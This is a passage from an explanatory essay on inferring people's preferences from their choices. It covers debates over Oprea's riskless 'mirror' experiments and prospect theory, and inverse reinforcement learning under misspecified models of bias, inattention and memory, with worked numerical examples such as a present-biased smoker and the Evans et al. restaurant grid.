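Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the same patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, for example that people are more sensitive to changes than to levels, and expected those principles to apply without risk too. They also wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Evidence that the patterns are irrational and also occur without risk would therefore support prospect theory.

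Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Economists usually call whatever a person chooses her preference, even if she chose badly. Oprea uses the word only for a ranking that reflects her welfare, as he explains in a footnote. Wakker thinks this misled readers into believing that the experiment had refuted prospect theory as a description of behaviour. In his reply to the blog, Oprea agreed that the theory is descriptive and said his results favour one long-standing interpretation of it, that it describes shortcuts and not tastes. Even if prospect theory predicted the $3.70 exactly, the friend of the woman with the lottery ticket could still be unsure whether to intervene, because the prediction wouldn't show whether the figure came from a shortcut or a taste.

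### Making it obvious that there is no risk

Bernheim and colleagues have since tested mirrors on a larger scale, with more than 4,000 participants across all their experiments. They asked people to choose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above or $1 below the gamble's expected value, so someone who cared only about expected value would take it half the time. They also scaled down the probabilities to look for the common ratio effect. Each choice had a mirror that paid each option's expected value for certain.

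The table shows how often people took the sure amount and how many percentage points that rate fell when the probabilities were scaled down. For mirrors, the figures refer to the matching options.

| Version | Lotteries: sure amount | Lotteries: fall | Mirrors: sure amount | Mirrors: fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| People describe each option before choosing | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
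| Reminder that mirrors have no risk | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |

Making it clearer that mirrors carry no risk greatly weakened the patterns in mirrors but hardly changed them in lotteries. By having participants describe the options, Bernheim and colleagues could also see who had mistaken a mirror for a lottery. When people made this mistake, they chose the sure amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they didn't.

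These experiments also bear on Oprea's claim that comprehension errors mostly reflect low effort. If that claim is right, people who made no errors should depart less from expected value in lotteries too. In Oprea's format, they departed slightly more than people who made errors, taking the sure amount 81% of the time in lotteries and 49% in mirrors. Oprea's own lottery data show somewhat the opposite, so the question isn't fully settled.

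Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the similarity arose mainly because people mistook mirrors for lotteries. They also found some support for two other explanations, neither of which implies that the lottery choices were errors. Some people may have distrusted their own arithmetic and preferred an amount they didn't have to calculate. Others may have treated a mirror as a lottery to avoid the calculation.

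This is a serious problem for using mirrors to dismiss risk aversion or the common ratio effect as errors. These experiments used choices, not prices, so they don't settle whether the prices in the fourfold pattern are errors. They also don't affect the evidence that people respond less to the odds when the same odds are written as a complicated sum, because that evidence doesn't depend on mirrors.

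### Mirrors for time

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) applied the same idea to delayed payments. They asked 500 people to value amounts such as $50 in 12 months, and amounts such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time. They paid the shrunk amounts immediately, so impatience was irrelevant. The $50 is worth $48 after one shrinking, $30.64 after 12, and $1.62 after 84.

People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. If the payments had been delayed instead, the same pattern would look like hyperbolic discounting. The implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, for every 12 extra shrinkings.

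Nothing was delayed in the mirrors, yet when Enke and colleagues fitted the usual model of present bias to them, they got a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias. The model recovered the correct monthly discount factor of 0.96, so nearly all the error was in β.

Suppose someone has a monthly discount factor of 0.96 and no present bias, but treats every wait as closer to six months than it is. She treats one month as 3.5 months and 12 months as nine, so she values $50 in one month at $43.34 and $50 in 12 months at $34.63. An observer who fits the standard model to these values will estimate a β of about 0.88 and a monthly discount factor of 0.98.

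The observer can avoid this error by keeping the wait the same length. For example, the observer can ask her to compare a payment today with one in six months, and then a payment in six months with one in 12 months. Both waits are six months, so she misjudges them equally, and any difference in her answers must come from something else. Economists call this a front-end delay design. In the experiment, people were somewhat less impatient when both payments moved into the future, as present bias predicts. In mirrors, the effect went the other way. So some present bias over money seems to be real, but it is much smaller than the curve of people's valuations suggests.

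The evidence linking mirrors to actual delays is weaker. Answers in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34 across people, which is high for research on impatience but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The choices about delays were also hypothetical. Careless answers could again produce part of the pattern, since a price picked from the middle of the list is too low after one shrinking and too high after 84. But whether people were guessing or using a shortcut, the model's estimate of 0.85 would still indicate a present bias that wasn't there.

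### Checking understanding and asking about confidence

Bernheim and colleagues compared mirrors with two other methods. In one, they tested whether people understood each option by asking them to fill in a table of its possible payments and probabilities. In the other, they asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The three methods led to different conclusions about the same kinds of choices.

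| Method | Treats a choice or pattern as suspect if | Conclusion about risk aversion and the common ratio effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking understanding | The person describes an option wrongly | Not errors |
| Asking about confidence | Confidence is below 50 | Their absence is the error |
| Mirrors | The same pattern appears without risk | Errors |

People filled in 11% of the lottery tables incorrectly. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when they got the table right and 67% of the time when they got it wrong, so their caution doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding.

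But someone can describe her options correctly and still choose badly. In mirrors, the larger payment is the right choice, so Bernheim and colleagues could use them to measure how many errors the tables missed. People who filled in the table correctly chose the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who filled it in incorrectly, but about a quarter of all the wrong choices followed a correct table. The tables probably miss more errors in lotteries, where someone who knows the payments and probabilities still has to work out which option she prefers.

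When people's confidence was below 50, they took the sure amount only 43% of the time, compared with 78% when it was 50 or above. The common ratio effect also reversed at low confidence. If low confidence is a sign of error, the people making mistakes are those who take the risk rather than the cautious ones.

Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people why they had been less than fully confident, to find out what low confidence meant. For half of the lottery choices, a main reason was that the chosen option was risky. People gave a main reason that implied they might have chosen badly, such as not understanding the options well, for only 22% of lottery choices, compared with 52% for mirrors. So a gambler may say she is only 40% confident because she might lose, even if she doesn't doubt that she was right to bet.

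A more careful question, taken from earlier work by Enke and others, was how certain people were that the choice was their best decision given their preferences. With this question, the share of answers that expressed doubt about the decision rose from 22% to 38%, still a minority. People's explanations may be unreliable, but that would be another reason not to use their confidence as a test for mistakes. The link between uncertainty and weak responses in other experiments could still hold, although in these lotteries the less confident people responded more strongly to the numbers.

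### Estimating inattention from the choices

Researchers can also try to estimate from the choices themselves how often people were paying attention. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) does this for 1,224 Canadian high-school seniors, who each made 55 choices between gambles for real money. In its model, a student makes more effort when the stakes are high and less when a task is difficult or she is tired. The less effort she makes relative to the difficulty, the less likely her choice is to reflect her preference. The model gives less weight to choices that students probably made inattentively.

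Inattention can make a person look either more or less cautious than she is. Suppose a student would choose the safer gamble in eight of ten choices if she were paying attention, but picks at random in half of them. On average she chooses it 6.5 times, so she looks less risk-averse than she is. A bolder student who would choose the safer gamble only twice if she were paying attention chooses it 3.5 times on average, so she looks more risk-averse than she is. Asking the same questions again won't remove the error if the students are just as inattentive the second time.

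The experiment used two common types of task. In the simpler type, the gambles changed in an obvious order and each list began and ended with easy choices. The more complex type lacked these features. Ignoring inattention hardly affected estimates of risk aversion from the simpler tasks, but it biased those from the more complex tasks by about 50% for the median person.

Belzil and Jagelka's measure of effort also predicted how well the students did on a separate literacy test, so it probably does more than improve the model's fit. But the model assumes that each student has a stable attitude to risk, which shows in her choices when she makes enough effort. If she systematically misjudges probabilities even when concentrating, the model will treat the misjudgment as part of her preference.

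## What goes wrong when biased choices are read as noisy rational ones

Belzil and Jagelka try to separate careful choices from careless ones, but the most widely used methods for inferring preferences assume that a person always aims at the option that is best for her, and that anything else in her behaviour is noise.

### The standard method

Economists use this approach to estimate models of repeated choice. Machine-learning researchers use it in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the utility function that someone's behaviour pursues (they call it a reward function). The usual procedure is:

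1. Start with a candidate utility function, often a weighted sum of features such as a route's length, traffic and hills.
2. Work out how good each action is under that function, including its later consequences.
3. Turn those values into probabilities with the softmax rule, and multiply together the probabilities of everything the person did. The product is the likelihood.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the likelihood is as high as possible.

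Rawat and Rust trace how each field reached this procedure. In 1987 Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning. They looked for a reward function under which an expert's behaviour would beat every alternative by a clear margin. But even experts sometimes do the second-best thing, so real demonstrations are too noisy for that. Brian Ziebart and colleagues instead looked for the most random behaviour that matched the person's on average, for example in the distance driven on motorways. This is equivalent to maximising the likelihood under the softmax rule.

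Inverse reinforcement learning can forecast well. Ziebart's group correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in held-out data. Researchers working with Google Maps fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Route choice suits the method because drivers experience most of a route's advantages and drawbacks within the hour. But most work in the field also assumes that people discount exponentially and are neutral towards risk, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

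### The smoker again

Suppose each cigarette gives the smoker 6 units of pleasure immediately and harms her health by 8 units later, while not smoking is worth 0. She is present-biased, with β = 0.5, and does not otherwise discount the future. When she chooses, smoking is worth 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 to her. Under the softmax rule with α = 1, she smokes on 88% of occasions.

An observer using the standard method will estimate the utility that makes an 88% smoking rate most likely, which is +2. This fits her smoking rate perfectly, but without present bias a cigarette is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to her. As in the earlier example of a craving, the estimate has the wrong sign and more data doesn't correct it. The 95% interval would typically run from about 1.4 to 2.6 after 100 occasions, and from 1.94 to 2.06 after 10,000.

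The size of the error depends on the strength of the bias.

| β | How often she smokes | What the observer infers | Value without present bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | −2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 23% | −1.2 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 88% | +2 | −2 |

A weak present bias makes the estimate too high but leaves its sign correct. The sign becomes wrong when β falls below 0.75, which is Cheung, Tymula and Wang's average estimate for rewards other than money. So for someone whose pleasures and costs are in this proportion, a bias slightly stronger than average would lead the observer to infer the wrong sign.

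Treating −2 as the true value means taking the long-run view that O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend. Someone who sides with the smoker's morning self would say the observer got it right.

### Prediction and understanding

The observer who infers +2 will predict the smoker's next cigarette as well as anyone could. More of the same data won't expose the mistake, because the smoker will keep smoking 88% of the time. The mistake will show only when something changes that affects her choices differently from those of the noisy rational smoker the observer assumed.

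The observer correctly predicts the effect of a tax that takes away 3 units of utility at the moment of purchase. The tax lowers the value of smoking from +2 to −1, and the smoker smokes 27% of the time. The observer also predicts 27% if a warning convinces her that the later cost is 3 units higher than she thought. But she gives later costs only half their weight, so the value of smoking falls only to +0.5, and she smokes 62% of the time. The observer is also wrong if the smoker decides the evening before whether to smoke the next day. The pleasure and the cost are then both in the future, so she halves both. Smoking is worth 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1, and she chooses it 27% of the time, while the observer predicts 88%.

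The observer correctly predicts the effect of the tax but can still be wrong about her welfare. The observer counts each cigarette the tax prevents as a loss of 2 units to her, when on the long-run view it is a gain of 2.

A recent study of serialised fiction, which Rawat and Rust describe, raises the same problem. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) inferred the preferences of readers who decide after each episode whether to continue. Their model accurately predicted how readers would respond in a field experiment. They also used it to compare ways of charging, and found that a publisher would earn more by putting paywalls at the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. That forecast could be right whether readers pay at a cliffhanger because they value the next episode or because they can't resist it. But whether the paywalls make readers better off depends on why they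 pay.

### A platform that means well

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) apply this distinction to online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, although the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

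In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and the forward-looking self's preferences count as the user's real ones. She views items, such as posts or videos, one after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and she goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v on average while she wants more, and nothing once she doesn't. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

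She therefore views an average of 1/(1 − q) items that she wants. She then views an average of p/(1 − p) more, because she can't leave until an item fails to catch the impulsive self. If continuing is worthwhile on balance, this gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table shows what happens when v is 3 and W is 1.

| Version of the platform | p | q | Items per session | Utility per session |
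| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 19 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |

If p were 0, longer sessions would always mean happier users, and a platform that wanted to help them could safely maximise session length. Here, maximising session length leads it to choose the third version, which is the worst for the user. If the platform then raises p to 0.92, the average utility of a visit falls to −1.5. The forward-looking self also decides whether to visit at all, so she quits, even though the platform would have measured steadily rising engagement until then.

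Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that cares only about its users, so the harm in their model comes entirely from misreading behaviour. The model shows how misreading behaviour could harm users, but not how often it does. They cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These results fit the model, but they would also fit the usual complaint that platforms neglect users' interests for profit.

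### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

A mismatch between how an observer assumes people choose and how they do choose is called misspecification. Every simple model of human choice has some, so it matters which kinds an observer can get away with. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the standard models. Let g be the process that turns a person's true utilities U into behaviour, and let f be the process that the observer assumes. With unlimited data, the observer arrives at utilities U′ that satisfy:

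f(U′) = g(U)

If f and g differ, U′ can differ from U. Whether this is harmless depends on what the observer needs U′ for.

Suppose the observer only needs to know which action is best in each situation. Skalse and Abate proved that the softmax model then gives the right answer exactly when the person takes the truly best action more often than any other. The theorem also requires her to take every action at least occasionally, but her behaviour can otherwise follow any pattern. The smoker takes the best action most often if her β is 0.9, but not if it is 0.5.

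Reading biased choices as noisy rational ones is much riskier when the observer needs to know more than which action is best. Suppose a diner values noodles at 3, pizza at 2 and burgers at 0. She eats noodles 60% of the time, pizza 10% and burgers 30%, because the burger bar is on her way home and the smell draws her in. The observer correctly infers that noodles are her favourite, but wrongly infers that she prefers burgers to pizza. If the noodle shop closes, the observer will send her for burgers, which she likes least.

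An observer who needs to rank every possible plan correctly, including plans with chance outcomes, can safely be wrong only about the amount of noise. For example, assuming that α is 1 when it is really 2 doubles every inferred utility but leaves the ranking unchanged. An observer who assumes that people make no errors has no guarantee of identifying even the best action.

The observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys the smaller, more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. An observer who thinks she compared both packs will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

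Some errors of this kind do no harm on average. The gains and losses cancel out if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options and the observer is as likely to assume too many options as too few. In the worst case, the person picks the best of her few options, but the observer believes she picked the worst of many and infers the opposite of her preference. Freedman and colleagues also simulated someone crossing a grid with patches of lava, who considered only routes that ended at a marked goal. Those routes all crossed lava, but a route that stopped short of the goal would have avoided it. The observer wrongly assumed that she had rejected that route, and badly misjudged what she wanted.

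### Whether small mistakes stay small

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct utilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that the standard models do not guarantee this. They measured error on a scale from 0, where two utility functions rank every plan the same way, to 1, where they rank the plans in reverse. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, or about what she expects her actions to lead to, the error can exceed 0.5, at which point the inferred utilities bear little relation to the true ones.

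Suppose a course takes 895 units of effort now and brings a student benefits worth 1,000 a year later. Her discount factor is 0.90 per year, so the benefits are worth 900 to her now. The course is therefore worth +5, and with α = 1 she enrols more than 99% of the time. An observer who knows the benefits but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values them at 910 and infers that the effort must be 905, which is only about 1% too high. But if another course takes the same effort and brings benefits worth 900 immediately, the observer will predict that she will almost never enrol, when she almost always will.

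The example works because large amounts nearly cancel, so a small difference decides the choice. The theorem also relies on gains and losses that cancel over time at one discount factor but not at another. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid the problem by ruling out such utility functions in advance, provided the true one is not among them. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

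Another of their theorems shows that if behaviour changes continuously with utility, as it does under the softmax rule, a tiny error in predicted behaviour, whatever its source, can reverse the inferred preferences almost completely. The simplest case is near-indifference. With α = 1, someone who values tea 0.01 units more than coffee chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A bias that shifted the first person's choices half a percentage point towards coffee would make her look like the second. The mistake may not matter if she hardly cares which she drinks, but a very noisy chooser with a strong preference would produce the same percentages.

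*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but it first proves that when choices lie on a continuous scale, for any set of observations there is a tiny bias that would make the inference badly wrong. For example, a person setting a dial between 0 and 1 might want it near 0 but also have an odd attraction to a sliver of settings next to 1, so narrow that she almost never lands in it. Her overall behaviour matches the softmax rule almost exactly. But if the only setting the observer sees falls in that sliver, the observer will infer that she wants the dial near 1.

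They think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the observer happens to see. Under an extra condition, they proved that the error stays within a limit:

average squared error in the inferred utilities ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the ones the observer's model gives for her true utilities, and is 0 when they match. The condition requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards by at least an amount c as the utilities change. Roughly, an action can't become less popular as some utility rises and then more popular again as it rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't turn her towards vanilla. The condition can fail even in simple problems. In one of the paper's examples, going up is the best move when a reward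 is small or large, but not when it is in between.

The smoker meets the condition, as long as her utilities lie within a limited range. D is 0.05 and the squared error is 0.64 when β is 0.9, compared with 1.52 and 16 when β is 0.5. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to D, so an observer with a better model of her would get a better estimate.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with a video game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players mostly failed to allow for gravity, so they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's behaviour. They first used a model of near-perfect play, then mixed in more and more of the players' real habits. The estimates improved steadily as the model became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the players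 had one simple goal, which the researchers already knew.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues' limit on D for a wrong discount factor grows with the size of the utilities. For the student choosing a course, it exceeds 4,000, which is too high to rule out serious errors, since a D of 1.52 was enough to reverse the smoker's preference. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single utility function fits the data best, which is usually false, and that their measure of error can mislead. It treats doubling every utility as a large error, although this changes no decision, and reversing a set of very small utilities as a small one. These are serious objections to treating the limit as a general guarantee, but Hong and colleagues' finding that more accurate models gave better estimates in the cases they tested still stands.

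### What a bias can reveal

An observer who uses the wrong model of someone's choices can end up further from the truth than one who ignores those choices. Suppose an observer initially thinks smoking is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 to a smoker, and then sees her smoke nine times and refuse once. If the observer allows for noise but not bias, each cigarette multiplies the odds of +2 by 7.4 and each refusal divides them by 7.4. The odds of +2 end up at almost nine million to one, even if the true value is −2 and she smokes because of a bias.

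In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found this in simulations too. They also found that a biased person can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational one if the observer models her bias correctly.

In the simplest case, noise in a person's choices shows how strongly she prefers one option to another. Someone who never makes mistakes always takes the better of two routes, whether it is better by 1 unit or by 4. Someone who follows the softmax rule takes the worse route far more often when the difference is 1 unit than when it is 4.

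Systematic biases can help in a similar way. Chan and colleagues describe a driver about to merge into traffic. If she plans well ahead, she does the same thing whether or not she likes to drive fast, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. If she looks only a moment ahead, she drives worse, but the observer can infer her preference because she merges and stays in her lane if she prefers low speeds and starts to overtake if she prefers high ones.

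Chan and colleagues tested how often biased behaviour reveals more about a person's preferences than optimal behaviour does. They simulated people with several kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, optimism and the illusion of control, in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems. After 30 observed steps, every kind of bias except one had some strength at which it revealed more than optimal behaviour did. The exception combined loss aversion with diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses. But many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made preferences harder to infer. The results also come only from simulated people, because scoring the inferences requires knowing the true utilities, which nobody knows for real people.

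In the best cases, the observer knew the exact form and strength of the bias, which is unrealistic. But Chan and colleagues found some evidence that knowing the right kind of bias, without its exact strength, still gives better results than assuming noise. The smoker illustrates why. Suppose the observer knows that a cigarette does her 8 units of harm later, but guesses that her β is 0.6 when it is really 0.5. From her smoking 88% of the time, the observer would infer an immediate pleasure of 6.8, since 6.8 − 0.6 × 8 = 2. The observer would then estimate that, without present bias, a cigarette would be worth 6.8 − 8 = −1.2 to her. This estimate is too high, but it has the right sign, as would the estimate from any guess below 0.75. If the observer doesn't know the later harm, however, even the correct β isn't enough, because she would smoke just as often if a cigarette gave her 2 units of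 pleasure and did her no harm.

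## Inferring preferences and biases together

The smoker's choices at the moment of temptation can't separate how much she enjoys cigarettes from how heavily she discounts their harm, but adding her choices after the warning and on the evening before can. Call the immediate pleasure of a cigarette x and the later harm y. If the observer knows that α is 1 and that she discounts the future only through present bias, her three smoking rates are enough:

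1. On the spot, she smokes 88% of the time, so x − βy = 2.
2. After the warning about 3 extra units of harm, she smokes 62% of the time. The value of smoking has fallen by 1.5, which is half of 3, so β is 0.5.
3. Deciding the evening before, she chooses to smoke 27% of the time, so β × (x − y) = −1.

The only solution is x = 6 and y = 8, so without present bias a cigarette would be worth −2 to her. The observer has found her preference and the strength of her bias together, but had to assume what kind of bias it was.

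### A probability for every possible person

Evans and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They describe a person by five unknowns:

- her utilities
- her beliefs, such as how likely she thinks it is that a shop is open
- her type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting
- her discount rate, k, in the hyperbolic formula
- her noise parameter, α, in the softmax rule

Bayes's theorem then gives the probability of each combination after the observer has seen what she did:

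P(person given actions) ∝ P(actions given person) × P(person)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(person) is the probability of the combination beforehand. Evans and colleagues treated all values within set limits as equally likely. The result is a joint posterior, which covers all the unknowns at once. To find the probability that she prefers a café to a donut shop, the observer adds up the probabilities of every combination in which the café has the higher utility, whatever beliefs and biases go with it.

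The hard part is P(actions given person), because a person's first step depends on what she expects to do later. Evans and colleagues handle this with a recursion, a formula that refers back to itself. The value of taking action a in situation s, seen from d steps away, is:

EU(a, s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(a′, s′, d + 1)

The first term is the discounted utility of the action itself. The second is the value of what comes next, averaged over the situations s′ that might follow and the actions a′ she might then take. To predict a′, she applies the softmax rule to the values of her later options. Those values depend on her predictions about still later actions, and so on until the walk ends.

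Naive and sophisticated people differ only in the delay they use to predict their later choice, a′. A naive person uses d + 1 because she assumes she will evaluate that choice as she does today, while a sophisticated person uses 0 because she knows the choice will then be immediate. Both use 0 when they choose. A person who is unsure about the world also averages over the situations she thinks possible, and updates her beliefs when she sees new evidence, such as a closed shop.

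### The restaurant grid

Evans and colleagues applied the method to people looking for lunch on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the donut shops, and she goes in there. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that shop and eats at the café.

An invented example shows how the recursion produces both walks. Suppose k is 1 and walking takes no effort. Donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while the café is worth 0 on arrival and 12 one step later. The first donut shop is two steps from the start and the second is three. The café is four steps from the start by the direct route and six by the long one.

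| Option | Value from the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First donut shop | 1.33 | |
| Second donut shop | 0.90 | 6 |
| Café by the direct route | 2.00 | 4 |
| Café by the long route | 1.50 | |

Alice is naive. From the starting point, she values the café by the direct route at 2.00 and the donuts at 0.90, so she expects to walk past the donut shop. At its door, the donuts are worth 6 to her and the café 4, so she goes in. Beth has the same utilities but is sophisticated. She foresees that the direct route would end in donuts, which are worth only 0.90 to her from the starting point, so she takes the long route, which is worth 1.50.

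Alice's walk is a mistake whichever food she prefers. If she prefers the café, she should have kept walking, and if she prefers donuts, she should have gone to the nearer branch. An observer who allows only for noise has to assume a lot of noise. An observer who allows for naivety can infer that she values the café more than donuts overall, but not by enough to resist them. With the other numbers fixed, Alice's walk fits any café value between 8 and 18, and Beth's fits any between about 10.7 and 18. At lower values Beth would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and at higher values she could have walked past the second one without giving in.

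False beliefs could also explain the same behaviour. If the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she may have set out for noodles thinking it was open, then settled for the café. The joint posterior links what she believed to what she likes. If she was confident that the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes them. Similarly, Alice may not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or she may prefer the second branch.

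More walks of the same kind won't necessarily settle such questions, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally reveals too little about their utilities to identify the best plan for them. In one of their examples, joining a gym has a utility of −1, and exercising has a utility of −16 but brings a benefit of 30 one step later. With k = 1, a naive woman values joining and then exercising at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Suppose another woman gets a utility of 1 from joining and −1 from exercising, with no later benefit. She also joins and goes home, by the same margins. Without discounting, the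 first woman would gain 14 units by exercising and the second would lose 1.

### Comparing the method with human observers

Evans and colleagues compared their inferences with those of ordinary people in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

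In the second experiment, people saw no earlier walks and didn't know whether the walker had accurate information. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". Both the participants and the model ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation. The model ranked temptation lower because it explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. In the invented example, if the café's value could have been anything from 0 to 40, temptation would explain Alice's walk in only a quarter of that range. Participants and the model also had the same top three categories, since both ranked "other" last.

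In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks by the same person, who ate donuts twice and took the long way to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, although she had chosen it less often. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

A calculation shows how one walk can be stronger evidence than two others. Suppose someone who prefers donuts would make each of the donut walks 90% of the time, but would go the long way to the café only 5% of the time. The probability that she makes all three walks is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.041. Suppose someone who prefers the café but is prone to temptation would make each walk 40% of the time. The probability that she makes all three is 0.064. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers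 the café is 61%. If the donut lover would take the long way only 1% of the time, that probability rises to 89%. Evans and colleagues likewise found that their figure rose above 59% when they assumed beforehand that high noise was less likely.

Among the human participants, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café, which is weak support for the model. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, but a 95% interval for 50 people is about 14 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. The 54% also isn't directly comparable with the model's 59%, because if all 50 people had been 59% sure that she preferred the café, all 50 would have said so. The result does suggest that people don't simply count visits, since almost everyone would then have answered donuts, but guessing could also produce an even split.

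A more basic limit of these experiments is that Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody can check what they really want. Agreement with human observers shows that the method explains behaviour much as people do, but this is evidence of accuracy only if people are good at reading each other's preferences. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at this in simple, familiar situations. That is plausible for choosing lunch, but less so for smoking, where observers may disagree about whether temptation is part of what a person wants. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

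### Attention and memory

Later researchers have added other limits to their models of people. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled drivers who plan well but notice only some of the objects around them. A driver is more likely to notice an object if it matters for her route, but she may also habitually notice or ignore objects of that kind. If she habitually ignores ice, she plans as if the road were dry and may slide into a parked car.

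An observer using the standard method might infer that she likes driving on ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by letting the standard method include a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones, and adjust the noise and the discount factor as well. The fit was still poor, because the simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model predicted mostly crossing the first and sometimes failing to reach the goal. A poor fit can therefore sometimes show that a model of a person's choices is wrong, but there was no such sign with the model that matched the smoker's 88% exactly.

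Banerjee and colleagues could recover habits of attention to ice and cones when they used the correct kind of model on 1,000 simulated drivers. They had more trouble with parked cars, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers attended to them whatever their habits, and so the habits rarely affected their driving. In a more realistic test, they placed simulated drivers in ten recorded traffic scenes and recovered three biases from 12 minutes of driving per driver.

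Forgetting can also look like a strange preference. Someone searching for her phone may look in several unlikely places because she has forgotten where she last used it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) studied this in *More Than Irrational* by simulating a walker in a maze. The walker can look at an object in a side room, and then has to choose the exit marked with the same object. At every step, each of the walker's memories of the object disappears with probability θ.

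With θ = 0, she looks once and goes straight to the correct exit. With θ = 0.4, a single memory has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps, so she looks for longer and stores several memories. With θ = 0.7, she sets off, forgets and goes back to check. With θ = 1, looking is useless, so she guesses. An observer who assumed perfect memory might think that the walkers who linger or return enjoy the side room.

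To infer θ, the observer also has to guess what the walker remembers at each moment, and the number of possible memory histories quickly becomes unmanageable. Zhu and colleagues therefore used particle filtering. They simulated many walkers with different values of θ and random histories of forgetting. After each real move, they gave more weight to the simulated walkers that would probably have made it. Within 100 steps, the average estimate of θ was less than 0.01 from the true value. This was an easy test, because the true value was always one of 11 candidates and the observer knew exactly how forgetting worked.

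The estimates could still be useful to someone trying to help. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated assistant that learned to leave alone walkers with good memories, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and give directions to those who forgot almost everything.

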